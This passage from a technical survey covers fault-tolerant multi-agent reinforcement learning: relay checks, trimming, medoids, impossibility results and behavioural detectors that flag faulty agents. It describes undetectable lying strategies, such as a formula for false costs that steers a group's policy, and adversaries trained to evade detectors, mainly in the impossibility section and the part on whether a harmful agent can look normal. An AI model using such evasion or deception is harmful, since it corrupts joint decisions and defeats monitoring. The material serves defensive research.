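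Let F be the largest number of faulty agents among any honest agent's neighbours. To check its neighbour j, agent i needs the value of each of j's other neighbours. For each such neighbour h, either i must hear h directly, or at least 2F + 1 of i's neighbours must hear h and be able to relay its value. At most F of those relays are false, so the true copies are in the majority. With only 2F relays, F true copies could be tied with F identical false ones. Yuan and Ishii prove that this condition on the network is both necessary and sufficient for catching every agent that breaks the rule. For the honest agents to reach agreement, the network must also stay connected after the faulty agents are cut off.

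Relaying doesn't help on a ring or a grid. Even for F = 1, the condition requires a value from two steps away to reach an agent through at least three intermediaries. On a ring of five or more agents it arrives through only one, and on a grid through one or two. But the condition can hold in networks where the vote is useless. Yuan and Ishii describe a network of three layers of 2F + 1 agents, in which each agent is linked to every agent in the adjacent layers and to none in its own. With F = 1 it has nine agents and half of all possible links. No two linked agents share a neighbour, so only X itself and agents with no link to X could flag X by vote. The relay check works everywhere in this network, because every value from two steps away arrives through at least three intermediaries.

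An agent also believes an accusation that it can't check itself when F + 1 of its neighbours make it, since at least one of them must be honest. When F = 1, two accusers are enough even in a neighbourhood of twenty, where the 2019 vote would need more than half. The lower threshold is safe only because honest agents in this problem never accuse one another by mistake.

In a simulation with nine agents, the three honest agents reached agreement even though the other six were faulty. Eight of the nine agents could hear everyone, and the ninth heard only three others. The attacks began at the third step, and the honest agents detected them at the fourth. This is consistent with the limit of 2F + 1, which applies when an observer relies on other units' verdicts and so needs most of those units to be working. An honest agent that hears everyone can check all the arithmetic itself. In a fully connected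 group, the method works as long as two agents are honest. Yuan and Ishii show that if some links are missing and the faulty agents could be anywhere, the group again needs at least 2F + 1 members.

In a larger simulation, the method depended heavily on relays. Yuan and Ishii placed 100 agents at random in a square, gave them a fixed radio range, and ran each setting 20 times. In one kind of attack, the faulty agents kept reporting 120, while honest values started between 0 and 100. The relay check succeeded almost as often as plain averaging did with no attack, while the trimming method they compared it with did worse as the number of faulty agents grew. In the other kind, each faulty agent altered a value it relayed and then averaged correctly. The relay check did worse than trimming against this attack, but after they added 16 relay stations with a longer range, it again did much better.

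The method has two limits that adding relays can't remove. It assumes that a faulty agent sends the same message to all its neighbours. It also can't detect a false starting value, because an agent that starts with a wrong number and then averages correctly breaks no rule. Yuan and Ishii can only reject starting values outside a range fixed in advance.

### Can agents check a Q-learning update?

In Q-learning an agent's value changes with its own experience as well as its neighbours' reports, so others can't recompute it from those reports alone. But if they know everything else that went into the update, they can work out what reward the agent must have received.

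In the one-action task from the first section, each step earns a reward of 1. If the agreement weight is ten times the learning weight, an honest agent whose only neighbour is stuck at 0 settles at about 0.10. The gap between their reports is then probably too small for a comparison to detect. But the honest agent's 0.10 would pull up a neighbour that followed the rule, so to stay at 0 that neighbour would need a reward of −0.99 at every step. If the agreement weight is a hundred times the learning weight, the gap shrinks to 0.01, but the implied reward is still about −1. If all agents have the same reward, the fault is obvious at any learning rate.

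This could fix the main weakness of comparing Q-values, which is that averaging hides the evidence. However, it needs more information than the vote does, because the agents must see one another's states and actions and report their values for the next state. The idea still needs testing, and it gives a clear answer only if the agents know what reward to expect, since a reward of −0.99 could be genuine if rewards are private.

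### After a faulty agent is cut off

Detection doesn't undo the errors that honest agents have already absorbed. In Q-learning, new experience eventually corrects them if the learning rate is high enough, but plain averaging has no way to correct them. Yuan and Ishii (2024), in *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery*, use running totals to solve this problem for averaging. Each agent sends the sum of everything it has contributed so far, and its neighbours store that sum separately for each sender. When they catch a faulty agent, they can subtract its entire contribution, so the honest agents reach the exact average of their own starting values. The method also copes with faulty agents that are linked to each other and cover for one another, but it assumes that each faulty agent sends the same message to all its neighbours.

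Cutting off faulty agents also removes links, so honest agents may lose touch with one another. An attacker who knows the layout can target the agents that keep the network connected. In *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this by letting agents choose new neighbours. Each agent has a list of candidates but listens to only some of them, in the extreme case just one, which saves a lot of communication. When the agents detect a faulty agent, they announce it, drop it from their lists and pick replacements so that the honest agents stay connected. The agents still need many possible links. If each agent may have up to F faulty candidates, at least one of any two separate groups of agents must contain an agent with F + 1 or more candidates outside its own group.

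### Counting copies of a relayed Q-value

Lee and Panagou apply relaying to Q-learning itself, but for a different kind of fault. All their agents are honest, and the attacker alters or blocks messages on up to F links in each round. The 2019 vote does not help against this attack, because if the attacker changes agent k's report on its way to agent i, only agent i sees the false value and accuses k.

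Agents communicate in two rounds. In the first, every agent sends its neighbours its Q-value for the current state and action. In the second, it passes on all the values it has received. Each agent then groups the copies by the agent they are supposed to come from, and accepts a value only if it has received at least 3F + 1 identical copies.

The threshold comes from counting the false copies an attacker can produce. An attacked link can carry false messages in both directions, so in the first round up to 2F agents may receive a false value for agent k. They relay it as they received it. In the second round, the attacker can alter F more copies on their way to agent i. Agent i therefore receives at most 3F false copies, so a value that arrives 3F + 1 times must be what agent k sent.

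The true value must also arrive at least 3F + 1 times. If there are 6F + 1 routes from k to i, counting a direct link as one, the attacker can spoil at most 3F of them, which leaves 3F + 1. With one attacked link and seven routes, for example, at most three copies are false, so at least four are true.

Any two agents must have either at least 6F + 1 such routes between them or none, and the pairs with enough routes must connect the whole group. The condition rules out numbers in between because they would let the attacker make i accept k's value while k rejects i's. This one-way influence biases the result, and Lee and Panagou see it as the reason trimming generally gets only close to the correct values. Under their condition, acceptance is always mutual, so the agents in effect run ordinary QD-learning on a network that links every pair with enough routes. The original proof then applies,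 and all Q-values converge to the correct ones with probability one.

This requires many links. Even for F = 1, any two linked agents must share at least six other neighbours, so every agent needs at least seven neighbours and the smallest network is a fully connected group of eight. For F = 2, the smallest network has 14 agents. To build larger networks, Lee and Panagou choose 6F + 1 hubs, link them to one another, and link every other agent to all of them. In a network of 100 agents with F = 1, this uses only about 14% of the possible links. But each of the seven hubs has 99 neighbours and may have to relay 99 values to each of them, which is nearly 10,000 values per hub at every step.

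Their simulation has ten robots and six tasks, which the robots must complete in order. Each task needs two robots, and the group has to learn which pair to send. Each robot knows only its own costs, which differ from task to task and from pair to pair, and the chance of completing a task also depends on the pair. The network follows the recipe with seven hubs, which for ten agents means 42 of the 45 possible links. In every round the attacker picks one link at random and inserts the value 10,000, while the agents' own values start between 0 and 50. These are the pairs that the group learned to choose:

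| Task | No attack, ordinary QD-learning | Attack, with relayed copies | Attack, with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 9 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 4 and 7 | 4 and 7 | 4 and 7 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 6 |
| 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 9 |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 9 |

The group chose the right pair for all six tasks with relayed copies, but the wrong pair for four of them with trimming. Lee and Panagou don't report how much worse the wrong pairs were, and this is one example on a nearly complete network. The comparison also favours their method, because trimming is designed for a harder problem in which the agents themselves may be faulty.

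Their guarantee does not hold if an agent is faulty. Suppose an agent with a frozen table sends 50 to all its neighbours. They relay it unchanged, at least 3F + 1 identical copies arrive, and every recipient accepts the value. The method also spreads the faulty value further, because agents two steps away now average it as if they were linked to the faulty agent directly.

Treating a faulty agent as a set of attacked links doesn't help. A hub in the ten-agent network has nine links, so F would have to be 9, and each connected pair would need 55 routes. That would protect the values the hub relays for others, but not the value it reports as its own. If the hub reports 50 when the correct value is 0.5, the other agents will receive identical copies of 50, which confirm only that the hub sent it.

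## Can a liar be told from an honest agent with different rewards?

If rewards are private, a report that looks faulty may be honest, as in the example in the first section. Xie and colleagues show that this problem has no complete solution. If an algorithm always finds the team's best policy when everyone is honest, a single liar can lead it to a different policy with no risk of detection.

### A lie that no algorithm can detect

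A one-step task with two actions is enough to show how the proof works. The example uses costs, as the paper does, so lower numbers are better.

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 3, true costs | 5 | 4 |
| Total of the true costs | 7 | 10 |
| Agent 3, false costs | 3 | −2 |
| Total with the false costs | 5 | 4 |

The team should choose a under the true costs. Agent 3 prefers b, so it follows the learning rule perfectly but uses false costs of 3 for a and −2 for b (a negative cost is a reward). The total costs become 5 for a and 4 for b, so the group learns to choose b.

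In a second group, agent 3's costs really are 3 and −2, and everyone is honest. The right choice there is b, so the algorithm has to find it. Agents 1 and 2 receive the same messages in both groups, so whether they average those messages, vote on them or recompute them, they act the same way in both and choose b. If they accused agent 3 in the first group, they would also accuse it in the second, where it is honest.

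The false costs come from a simple formula. For each action, agent 3 takes its own true cost and subtracts everyone else's. For a, that gives 5 − (1 + 1) = 3, and for b it gives 4 − (3 + 3) = −2. The others' costs then cancel out of the total, which leaves agent 3's own costs of 5 and 4. The same formula works in every state of a longer task, so agent 3 can impose a whole policy. (The group learns average costs, so its values are a third of agent 3's own, but this doesn't change which action looks best.)

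Agent 3 has to know the others' costs to use the formula, and the definition of a Byzantine agent allows this. A less informed liar could exaggerate, for example by acting as if the cost of a were 1,000 and the cost of b were zero.

Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) gave an earlier version of this result in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*. In their problem, each agent has a private function, and the group looks for the number that minimises the sum of the functions. They conclude that no algorithm can both always find the optimum when every agent is honest and withstand a carefully designed attack.

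### What limits the liar?

The proof works only if an honest agent could have had the costs that the liar reports. If the group knows that every cost lies between 0 and 5, agent 3 can't claim −2. In this example, it can still make the group choose b by claiming 5 for a and 0 for b, which gives totals of 7 and 6.

A margin doesn't help either. Agent 3's true cost for a is 4 higher than the others', so the margin must be at least 4 to avoid flagging an honest agent 3. The false claims of 5 and 0 differ from the others' costs by 4 and 3, so they fall within the same margin.

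A larger group helps if the range of costs is known. Each honest agent here favours a by 2, and a liar whose reported costs must lie between 0 and 5 can favour b by at most 5, so it can outweigh two honest agents but not three. In a one-step task, one liar can reverse the choice only if the others' combined preference is smaller than the width of the range.

If all agents have the same reward and know it, the theorem does not apply, because no honest agent could have the rewards the liar claims. The check on implied rewards suggested in the previous section could then expose the lie.

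### Can the group at least serve its honest members?

A more modest goal is to ignore the faulty agents' interests and learn what is best for the honest ones. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can guarantee this either. The result covers policy evaluation, a simpler problem in which agents estimate the value of a fixed policy instead of looking for the best one.

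The proof's assumptions almost all favour the honest agents. The network is fully connected and has at least 3f + 1 agents, of which at most f are faulty. There are finitely many states, every agent sees the current state, and the rewards are bounded and not random. The faulty agents follow the policy and receive true rewards. They can lie only in the values they send, although they may send different values to different neighbours. The agents' estimates are linear functions of fixed features, but according to the paper, the result also holds for estimates stored in ordinary tables and for networks with missing links.

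In the proof, agents 1 to 4 always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. One of them counts as faulty but behaves exactly as an honest agent would, so no agent lies. The average reward of the honest agents is 3 if agent 1 is the faulty one and 2 if agent 4 is. Agents 2 and 3 see the same messages in both cases, so they reach the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one case.

This example is less alarming than the undetectable lie, because an estimate of 2.5 would be off by only 0.5 in either case, and a faulty agent that behaves perfectly does little harm. A second theorem in the paper has worse consequences for honest agents with unusual rewards. It relaxes the goal to any weighted average of the honest agents' rewards, and concerns how many of those agents are guaranteed some weight.

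Suppose agents 1 to 4 have rewards 1, 2, 2 and 4, respectively. If agent 4 is faulty, a weighted average of the honest rewards must lie between 1 and 2. If agent 1 is faulty, it must lie between 2 and 4. The two agents in the middle can't tell these cases apart, so their estimate has to be 2 in both. But if agent 4 is faulty, an estimate of 2 gives agent 1 no weight, although agent 1 is honest. In general, no algorithm that tolerates up to f faulty agents can guarantee that more than |N| − f honest agents have any weight, where |N| is the number of honest agents.

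### Trimming instead of accusing

A group that can't identify a liar can still limit the liar's influence. In the resilient version of QD-learning by Xie and colleagues, each agent discards extreme reports before it averages. It drops up to F of the values above its own, starting with the highest, and up to F of those below, starting with the lowest, where F is the largest number of faulty neighbours that any honest agent has.

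Suppose F = 1 and an agent's value is 0.35. Its four neighbours report 0.30, 0.32, 0.40 and 0.90, and the last report is false. With an agreement weight β of 0.2, ordinary QD-learning would move the agent to the average of all five values, 0.454, before any learning from new experience. With trimming, the agent drops the lowest and highest reports, 0.30 and 0.90, and uses the other two to move to 0.354. This discards an honest report along with the false one and doesn't identify which is false.

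The faulty agent could report 0.39 to avoid the cut. The agent would then drop 0.40, keep 0.39 and move to 0.352, so the lie would do almost no damage. In general, the agent keeps a false value above its own only if it has dropped F values at least as high. At most F − 1 of those can have come from other faulty neighbours, so at least one is honest. The same argument applies to false values below the agent's own. Every false value the agent keeps therefore lies between two honest values, one of which may be its own.

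The range in which a false value can escape trimming therefore shrinks as honest agents come to agree, and nobody has to estimate their differences in advance.

It also handles the frozen table that made the vote fail at low learning rates. In the one-action task from the first section, the correct value is 10. Suppose four honest agents with identical values share a network with one agent stuck at 0. Each honest agent drops the 0 in every round, and the other three reports equal its own value. The honest agents therefore learn as if the stuck agent were absent and reach 10 at any learning rate. Under ordinary QD-learning with equal weights, they would settle at 0.91.

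### What does trimming guarantee?

Each honest agent has optimal Q-values that it would learn alone from its own rewards. Xie and colleagues define R as the largest gap between any two honest agents' optimal Q-values for the same state and action. According to their theorem, every honest agent's Q-values eventually come within R of the correct values for the honest agents as a team. If the team's values for different actions in each state are at least 2R apart, every honest agent also learns the team's best policy.

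The theorem allows faulty agents to do anything. It requires the learning weight α to shrink to zero while β stays constant, and all agents to see the same state and action at every step. The network must also meet a condition described below. The paper contains no experiments.

If all honest agents have the same reward, R is zero, so the group should be able to reach the right values by trimming, without accusing any agent. This is also the setting where comparing Q-values makes the most sense.

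With private rewards the guarantee is much weaker. In a one-step task, if the team's values for two actions are at least 2R apart and R is above zero, every honest agent already prefers the better action on its own. So the guarantee covers only cases where the honest agents have no real conflict of interest. This weakness may help explain why trimming chose the wrong pair of robots for four of six tasks in Lee and Panagou's test, described in the last section. Each robot in that test had private costs of up to 50, so R was probably far too large for the guarantee to apply.

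In longer tasks, the error can exceed R (this example and the next calculation are not in the paper). Suppose there is one state, the group repeatedly chooses between a and b forever, and γ is 0.9. Three honest agents have a cost of 0 for a and 1 for b, a fourth honest agent has a cost of 1 for a and 0 for b, and a faulty fifth agent copies the first three. Alone, each honest agent would always choose its zero-cost action, so its own optimal Q-values are 0 and 1, and R is 1. The honest agents' best joint policy is always to choose a, which has an average cost of 0.25 per agent per step, or a discounted total of 2.5. With trimming, the first three agents drop the fourth's report, and everyone settles on a value of 0 for a. The error is 2.5, although the group still chooses the right action.

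R fails here because each agent's optimal values are calculated as if the team always acts as that agent prefers, which cannot be true for all the agents at once. The paper also gives an upper limit on R, which is the largest gap between two honest agents' immediate costs, divided by 1 − γ. This limit is 10 in this example, and it is a safer bound on the error than R.

Random rewards can leave a smaller error even when R is zero. Suppose five agents have the same average reward, but each measures it with independent random errors of standard deviation s. If the faulty agent always reports a huge number, every honest agent drops that report as the highest. Each honest agent, except the one with the lowest value, also drops the lowest honest report. The average of the honest values therefore gradually rises. In a one-step task with β = 0.2, it settles about 0.22s too high, however small α becomes.

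The proof does not capture this effect because it averages out the randomness before any reports are dropped, while in practice agents choose which reports to drop using values that still contain the randomness. The error disappears if all agents observe the same reward at each step. It should also fade if β shrinks over time, as in the original QD-learning. Any error that remains is modest compared with the unlimited control that a faulty agent has over an undefended group.

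The honest values may also keep changing, because the theorem only limits how far they can be from the correct values. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) notes the same weakness in trimming for distributed optimisation.

### What does trimming cost?

The main drawback of trimming is that it can exclude honest agents with unusual rewards. Suppose there are five honest agents. Four have costs of 1 for action a and 3 for action b, and the fifth has costs of 20 and 4. The total costs are 24 for a and 16 for b, so the team should choose b. With F = 1, the first four agents drop the fifth agent's report for each action and settle on values of 1 and 3. The fifth agent's values then drift towards theirs, and the group chooses a. The theorem of Hairi and colleagues implies that any method that protects against one liar risks ignoring an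 honest agent in this way.

Trimming can also slow learning when agents explore separately, as in the grid test by Shamsi and colleagues. Suppose one agent in a group of five is the first to reach the goal and raises its value from 0 to 0.8. The other four drop its report because it is the highest. The first agent drops only one of the four zeros it receives, so with β = 0.2 its value falls to 0.32. Plain averaging would have given every agent 0.16. With trimming, the discovery doesn't start to spread until a second agent reaches the goal. In the theorem's setting, all agents see the same events, so this doesn't happen if rewards are shared. However, the theorem doesn't cover the grid test.

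Trimming requires a stricter condition on the network than a vote does. Xie and colleagues require the network to be (2F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. This prevents the network from splitting into two groups that discard each other's reports. An agent may drop F reports from outside its group, and another F may come from faulty agents, so it needs 2F + 1 outside neighbours to be sure of keeping an honest report.

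For F = 1, the network must be 3-robust. *Resilient Consensus Through Event-based Communication* (2018) notes that a network's robustness can't exceed half the number of agents, rounded up. A fully connected group reaches this maximum, so at least five agents are needed for F = 1 and nine for F = 2. By contrast, a vote can in principle identify one faulty agent in a group of three.

The proof requires a group of five, but trimming can work in smaller groups. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) gives an exact condition for agents that only average, without learning, when at most F agents in the whole network are faulty and each sends the same value to everyone. A fully connected group of three satisfies this condition for F = 1. However, the condition guarantees only that the honest agents agree, and nobody appears to have extended the result to Q-learning.

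In larger networks, having many links doesn't guarantee robustness. The 2012 paper compares a network that stays connected after losing any four agents but isn't 3-robust with one that is 3-robust even though losing three agents could split it. Checking whether a large network is robust is also difficult. Lee and Panagou point out that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

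### Trimming and medoids in larger learners

Agents that use neural networks share long lists of parameters instead of single Q-values, and these lists have no obvious order from highest to lowest. *An Algorithm for Adversary Aware Decentralized Networked MARL* (Sarkar, 2023) adapts trimming to actor-critic learning by dropping the F highest and F lowest of the neighbours' parameters. The paper doesn't specify how to rank the lists, and it includes no convergence proof or experiment.

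Hairi and colleagues test a similar method, which trims each round's parameters before averaging. They prove that the honest agents end up agreeing, but only for agents with a single parameter, and the agreed value may keep changing. In their simulation, ten agents, two of them malicious, estimated the value of random movement in a navigation task with 40 features. Under an attack designed to exploit trimming, the error was comparable to that of plain averaging with no attack. This is encouraging, but their proof doesn't cover the 40-feature case.

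A medoid avoids the ranking problem because it depends only on distances. It is the received list with the smallest total distance to the others. For single numbers it is the median, so for the reports 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.90 the medoid is 0.35. *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, by Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, also uses a softer version, a weighted average in which a report's weight falls exponentially with its total distance from the others. A "temperature" sets how sharply the weights fall. For the same five reports, the weighted average is 0.346 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.441 at a temperature of 10, compared with 0.454 for a plain average. So the temperature, like a margin, has to suit the scale of the values.

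Bhowmick and colleagues prove that the result stays bounded, however extreme the attack, as long as a majority of agents in the neighbourhood are healthy. This guarantee is weaker than the one for trimming, because a bounded value can still be badly wrong.

In their simulation, eight agents learned to control simulated bodies, each in its own copy of the environment. An attacker altered what one agent sent in order to harm one of its neighbours. The soft version earned the highest average reward of the methods compared, with and without an attack. But the network was very sparse, and half the agents had only one neighbour. These agents can't outvote a faulty neighbour, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would protect them.

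### Recent work

By 2026 no method had removed the limit for faulty agents. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, review methods that combine trimming with other filters and conclude that these bring agents only close to the result they would reach without an attack. It is generally hard to work out how close. They attribute this gap to the one-way influence mentioned in the last section and to false values that fall within the accepted range and so enter the average. The upward creep in the example with random rewards comes from one-way influence, since the agent with the lowest value uses values from agents that do not use its own.

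Their own method gets exact results for a different problem, in which only messages can be false. It extends the copy-counting of their Q-learning paper, which made the same assumption, to actor-critic learning. They prove that, for any fixed policy, the agents' value and reward estimates converge to the same limits as without an attack, provided the estimates are linear functions of fixed features.

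The new version also needs far fewer links. For F = 1, three routes between two agents are enough, compared with seven before, so the smallest network has four agents instead of eight. Much of this reduction comes from assuming a weaker attacker, which can corrupt only F transmissions in total per time step. Previously, it could attack F links in each of two rounds, in both directions.

In a test of the method, ten simulated robots had to form a circle around a landmark, with one or two corrupted transmissions per step. Over five training runs, the robots earned about as much reward as they did without an attack. Robots using two other methods, both based on trimming, earned visibly less. The robots used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

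## Do agents catch more by watching behaviour than by comparing values?

Almost all the defences so far work on the numbers agents send one another. But a faulty agent may act strangely too. A robot with a jammed wheel goes in circles, and a traffic light with a crashed controller stays green. Teammates who can see this have evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's reports, and detectors that use it can catch seriously harmful behaviour within a few steps. However, nearly all the published tests involve teams that have finished learning, while Shamsi and colleagues designed their vote for agents that are still learning.

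### Predicting a teammate's next move

In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kazari, Shereen and Dán have each agent predict what its teammates will do and check whether they do it. After the team has learned its task and its policies are fixed, each agent trains one neural network per teammate on 20,000 episodes of normal play. The network uses only the agent's own observations to estimate how likely the teammate is to take each possible action next.

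At every step, the agent scores the action that the teammate actually took:

score = log (predicted probability of that action / predicted probability of the likeliest action)

The score is 0 if the teammate takes the most likely action and negative otherwise. The agent averages the scores over a window of recent steps or the whole episode so far, and flags the teammate if the average falls below a threshold.

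Suppose the network gives "up" a probability of 60%, "right" 30%, "down" 6% and "left" 4%. The four scores are 0, −0.69, −2.30 and −2.71. In situations like this, a teammate that follows its usual policy averages −0.45, and one that moves at random averages −1.43. A threshold of −1 would separate them over a long enough window. If the network gave each move 25%, every move would score 0, so the teammate couldn't look suspicious.

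The method assumes one compromised agent, although Kazari and colleagues expect it to work with more. They tested it in two StarCraft battles with teams of five and ten, a chase in which three agents hunt a prey, and a game in which five agents collect food. The adversary attacked either by choosing the victim's actions to minimise the team's reward or by falsifying what the victim observed.

Accuracy here is measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC was at least 0.999 in both battles and at least 0.96 in the chase. In the food game it was 0.979 for the attack on actions and 0.873 for the attack on observations.

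Detection was also fast where the victim had many possible actions. In the ten-agent battle, which can last 150 steps, detection took fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. The chase lasts only 25 steps and offers five actions, which all look about equally likely at the start, so detection took up a larger share of the episode.

### Adding up small deviations

Many robots choose how hard to push a motor instead of picking from a short list of moves. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) adapt the detector to such continuous actions. The network now predicts the mean and spread of a bell curve. For an action with one dimension, the score is minus half the square of the action's distance from the mean, with that distance measured in standard deviations.

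If the prediction is right, a normal agent's score has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2, where d is the number of dimensions. The 2023 score had no such fixed level, because its normal average depended on how predictable the situation was. With a known normal level, the agent can use a standard method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", to detect a lasting shift. It keeps a running total C:

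C ← max(0, C + (m − z)/σ − w)

Here z is the latest score, m and σ are its normal mean and standard deviation, and w is an allowance for ordinary variation. A second total, with m and z swapped, detects scores that are too high. The agent flags its teammate when either total passes its threshold.

For a one-dimensional action, m = −0.5 and σ = 0.71. Suppose w is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. An action two standard deviations from the prediction scores −2 and adds 1.62 to the first total. A teammate that acts this way at every step passes the threshold on the fourth. If it does so only once and then acts exactly as predicted, the total is back to zero two steps later. A teammate that matches the prediction exactly at every step is also suspicious, because normal behaviour varies. In that case the second total grows by 0.21 a step and passes the threshold on the 25th step.

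A practical threshold would have to be higher than 5, because a single action three standard deviations from the prediction adds 5.16, and a normal agent deviates that far about once in 370 steps.

The 2025 tests used four simulated tasks. Against the most harmful attack, the AUC was at least 0.993 in every task. When detection succeeded at a very low false-alarm rate, it took fewer than five steps. Two milder attacks were harder to detect. One made the victim act at random, and the other shifted each action slightly in the direction that lowered its expected value. The table compares the AUC with the damage, calculated here from the published rewards as a share of the worst attack's damage.

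| Task | Random actions: AUC | Damage | Slightly shifted actions: AUC | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five robots carry a package | 0.995 | 66% | 0.674 | 32% |
| Three agents chase a prey | 0.843 | 91% | 0.653 | 31% |
| Four agents chase a prey that can hide | 0.677 | 66% | 0.884 | 27% |
| Ten pistons move a ball | 0.997 | 18% | 0.581 | 9% |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited effect can escape detection. Their results support this for the pistons but not for the second chase, where random actions did two thirds as much damage as the worst attack and the AUC was only 0.677.

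Adding up evidence helped most against erratic behaviour. For random-action attacks on the package-carrying robots, the AUC was 0.68 with a plain window average and 0.99 with CUSUM. The detector also worked with two victims, because it judges each agent separately. In two tasks, the AUC was at least 0.98 even though an attack counted as detected only when both victims were caught.

The method works less well when a teammate has two very different normal actions. If the teammate can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a single bell curve has its mean between the two, so driving straight at the obstacle looks the most normal. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that the bell curve can be a poor fit here, but in the four tasks the average normal score was close to its predicted value.

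In these tests, a flag from any one teammate was enough to treat an agent as faulty. If teammates may lie, one of them could get an honest agent removed. Kazari and colleagues mention requiring several teammates to agree, which would combine behavioural evidence with a vote.

### Can a harmful agent look normal?

In the 2023 paper, Kazari and colleagues also trained an adversary that knew the detector and tried to avoid detection. In most tasks, the adversary had to do less harm to become harder to detect. In the food game, however, one attack did as much damage as the most harmful attack, but the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes. The researchers suggest that the agents' observations may have overlapped too little for them to judge one another, or that the task may have needed such precise cooperation that a small change could ruin it.

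Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, prove a lower bound on how much an agent's behaviour must change for it to harm the team. The bound assumes that everyone can see the full state, the rest of the team follows a fixed policy, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If two policies for the same agent give the team average rewards that differ by x per step, with later steps discounted, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies must be at least x²/2. This divergence is the average evidence per step for telling one policy from the other.

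This guarantee is strong for serious harm but weakens as the harm gets milder. If x is 0.5, an observer who knew both policies would need at most about 37 steps on average to reach odds of 100 to 1. If x is 0.1, the observer could need about 920. These step counts are not in the paper. Real detectors see only part of the state and don't know the faulty policy, so they may need more steps.

### The first agent to look abnormal may be a victim

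When one agent fails, its teammates face unfamiliar situations and may start to behave oddly too. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for the agent that failed first, which they call "Patient-0".

The method's first stage measures how stable each agent's choice is. It computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the agent's preferred action. It then slightly alters what the agent observes and measures the gap between the new loss and a straight-line prediction from the old one. For example, if the preferred action has a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. If the straight line predicts a rise to 0.12 but the probability actually drops to 70%, the new loss is 0.36 and the gap is 0.24. A large gap means small changes in what the agent sees could change what it does. The method flags an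 agent when its gap goes well outside the range seen in fault-free runs, and the first agent flagged becomes the suspect.

This suspect can be a victim if the faulty agent disturbs a more sensitive teammate. In one test, five agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks, and an attacker controlled agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The first alarm came at step 7, but it was for agent 1. Agent 3's signal stayed comparatively low during the attack.

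The second stage traces the disturbance back using each agent's critic, which estimates that agent's future reward from the full state and the whole team's actions. Shefin and colleagues treat a lower reward as a higher cost and take two derivatives of that cost with respect to a teammate's action. The first measures how strongly the action affects the agent's cost. The second measures whether the effect grows stronger or levels off as the action changes further in the same direction.

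For example, suppose agent 1's cost is x², where x is agent 3's action. At x = 1 the slope is 2, so increasing x by 0.5 would add 1.0 to the cost if the slope stayed constant. It adds 1.25 because the cost rises faster as x increases. If the cost were √x, the same increase would add 0.22 instead of the predicted 0.25, because the cost would rise more slowly as x increases.

The method counts only the steps where the effect speeds up. For each possible source, it adds up how far that agent's first-stage signal was from normal at those steps, giving more weight to recent ones. It then moves from the suspect to the teammate with the largest total and repeats the search from there. It stops when no remaining influence is large enough or when it returns to an agent it has already visited. In the five-agent example, the search went from agent 1 to agent 3.

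Shefin and colleagues tested the method on 500 episodes of the landmark task for each team size and 100 of a StarCraft battle, with teams trained by two algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO:

| Task | Training algorithm | Right after first stage | Victim-first errors corrected | Right after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Landmarks, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
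| Landmarks, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

The first stage is already right in most episodes, so the traceback raises accuracy by only 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points. The StarCraft result for MADDPG is puzzling because correcting 70.8% of all errors would have raised accuracy from 84.0% to about 95%, a larger gain than the traceback produced. Either the 70.8% figure doesn't cover many of the errors, or the traceback also overturned some correct answers.

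These accuracies apply only to episodes with a fault, so they don't show how often the method would flag an agent in a healthy team. The method also assumes that each failure starts with a single agent. If two agents failed independently, the traceback would follow only one trail and could miss one of them. Because the method needs the full state and every agent's action, it is better suited to investigating a failure afterwards than to continuous monitoring by the agents themselves.

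A vote on Q-values can lead to the same mistake in a sparse network. An honest agent next to the faulty one absorbs false values first. Its other neighbours may not receive values from the faulty agent, so the honest agent looks like the outlier to them. The 2019 rule has no second stage to trace the error back to its source.

### A hundred traffic lights

The detectors of Kazari and colleagues compare an agent with its own past behaviour, whereas Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, compares agents with one another. Each agent controls the traffic light at one junction of a simulated street grid and has learned which neighbours to listen to. The tests used grids of 25 and 100 junctions, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the lights faulty.

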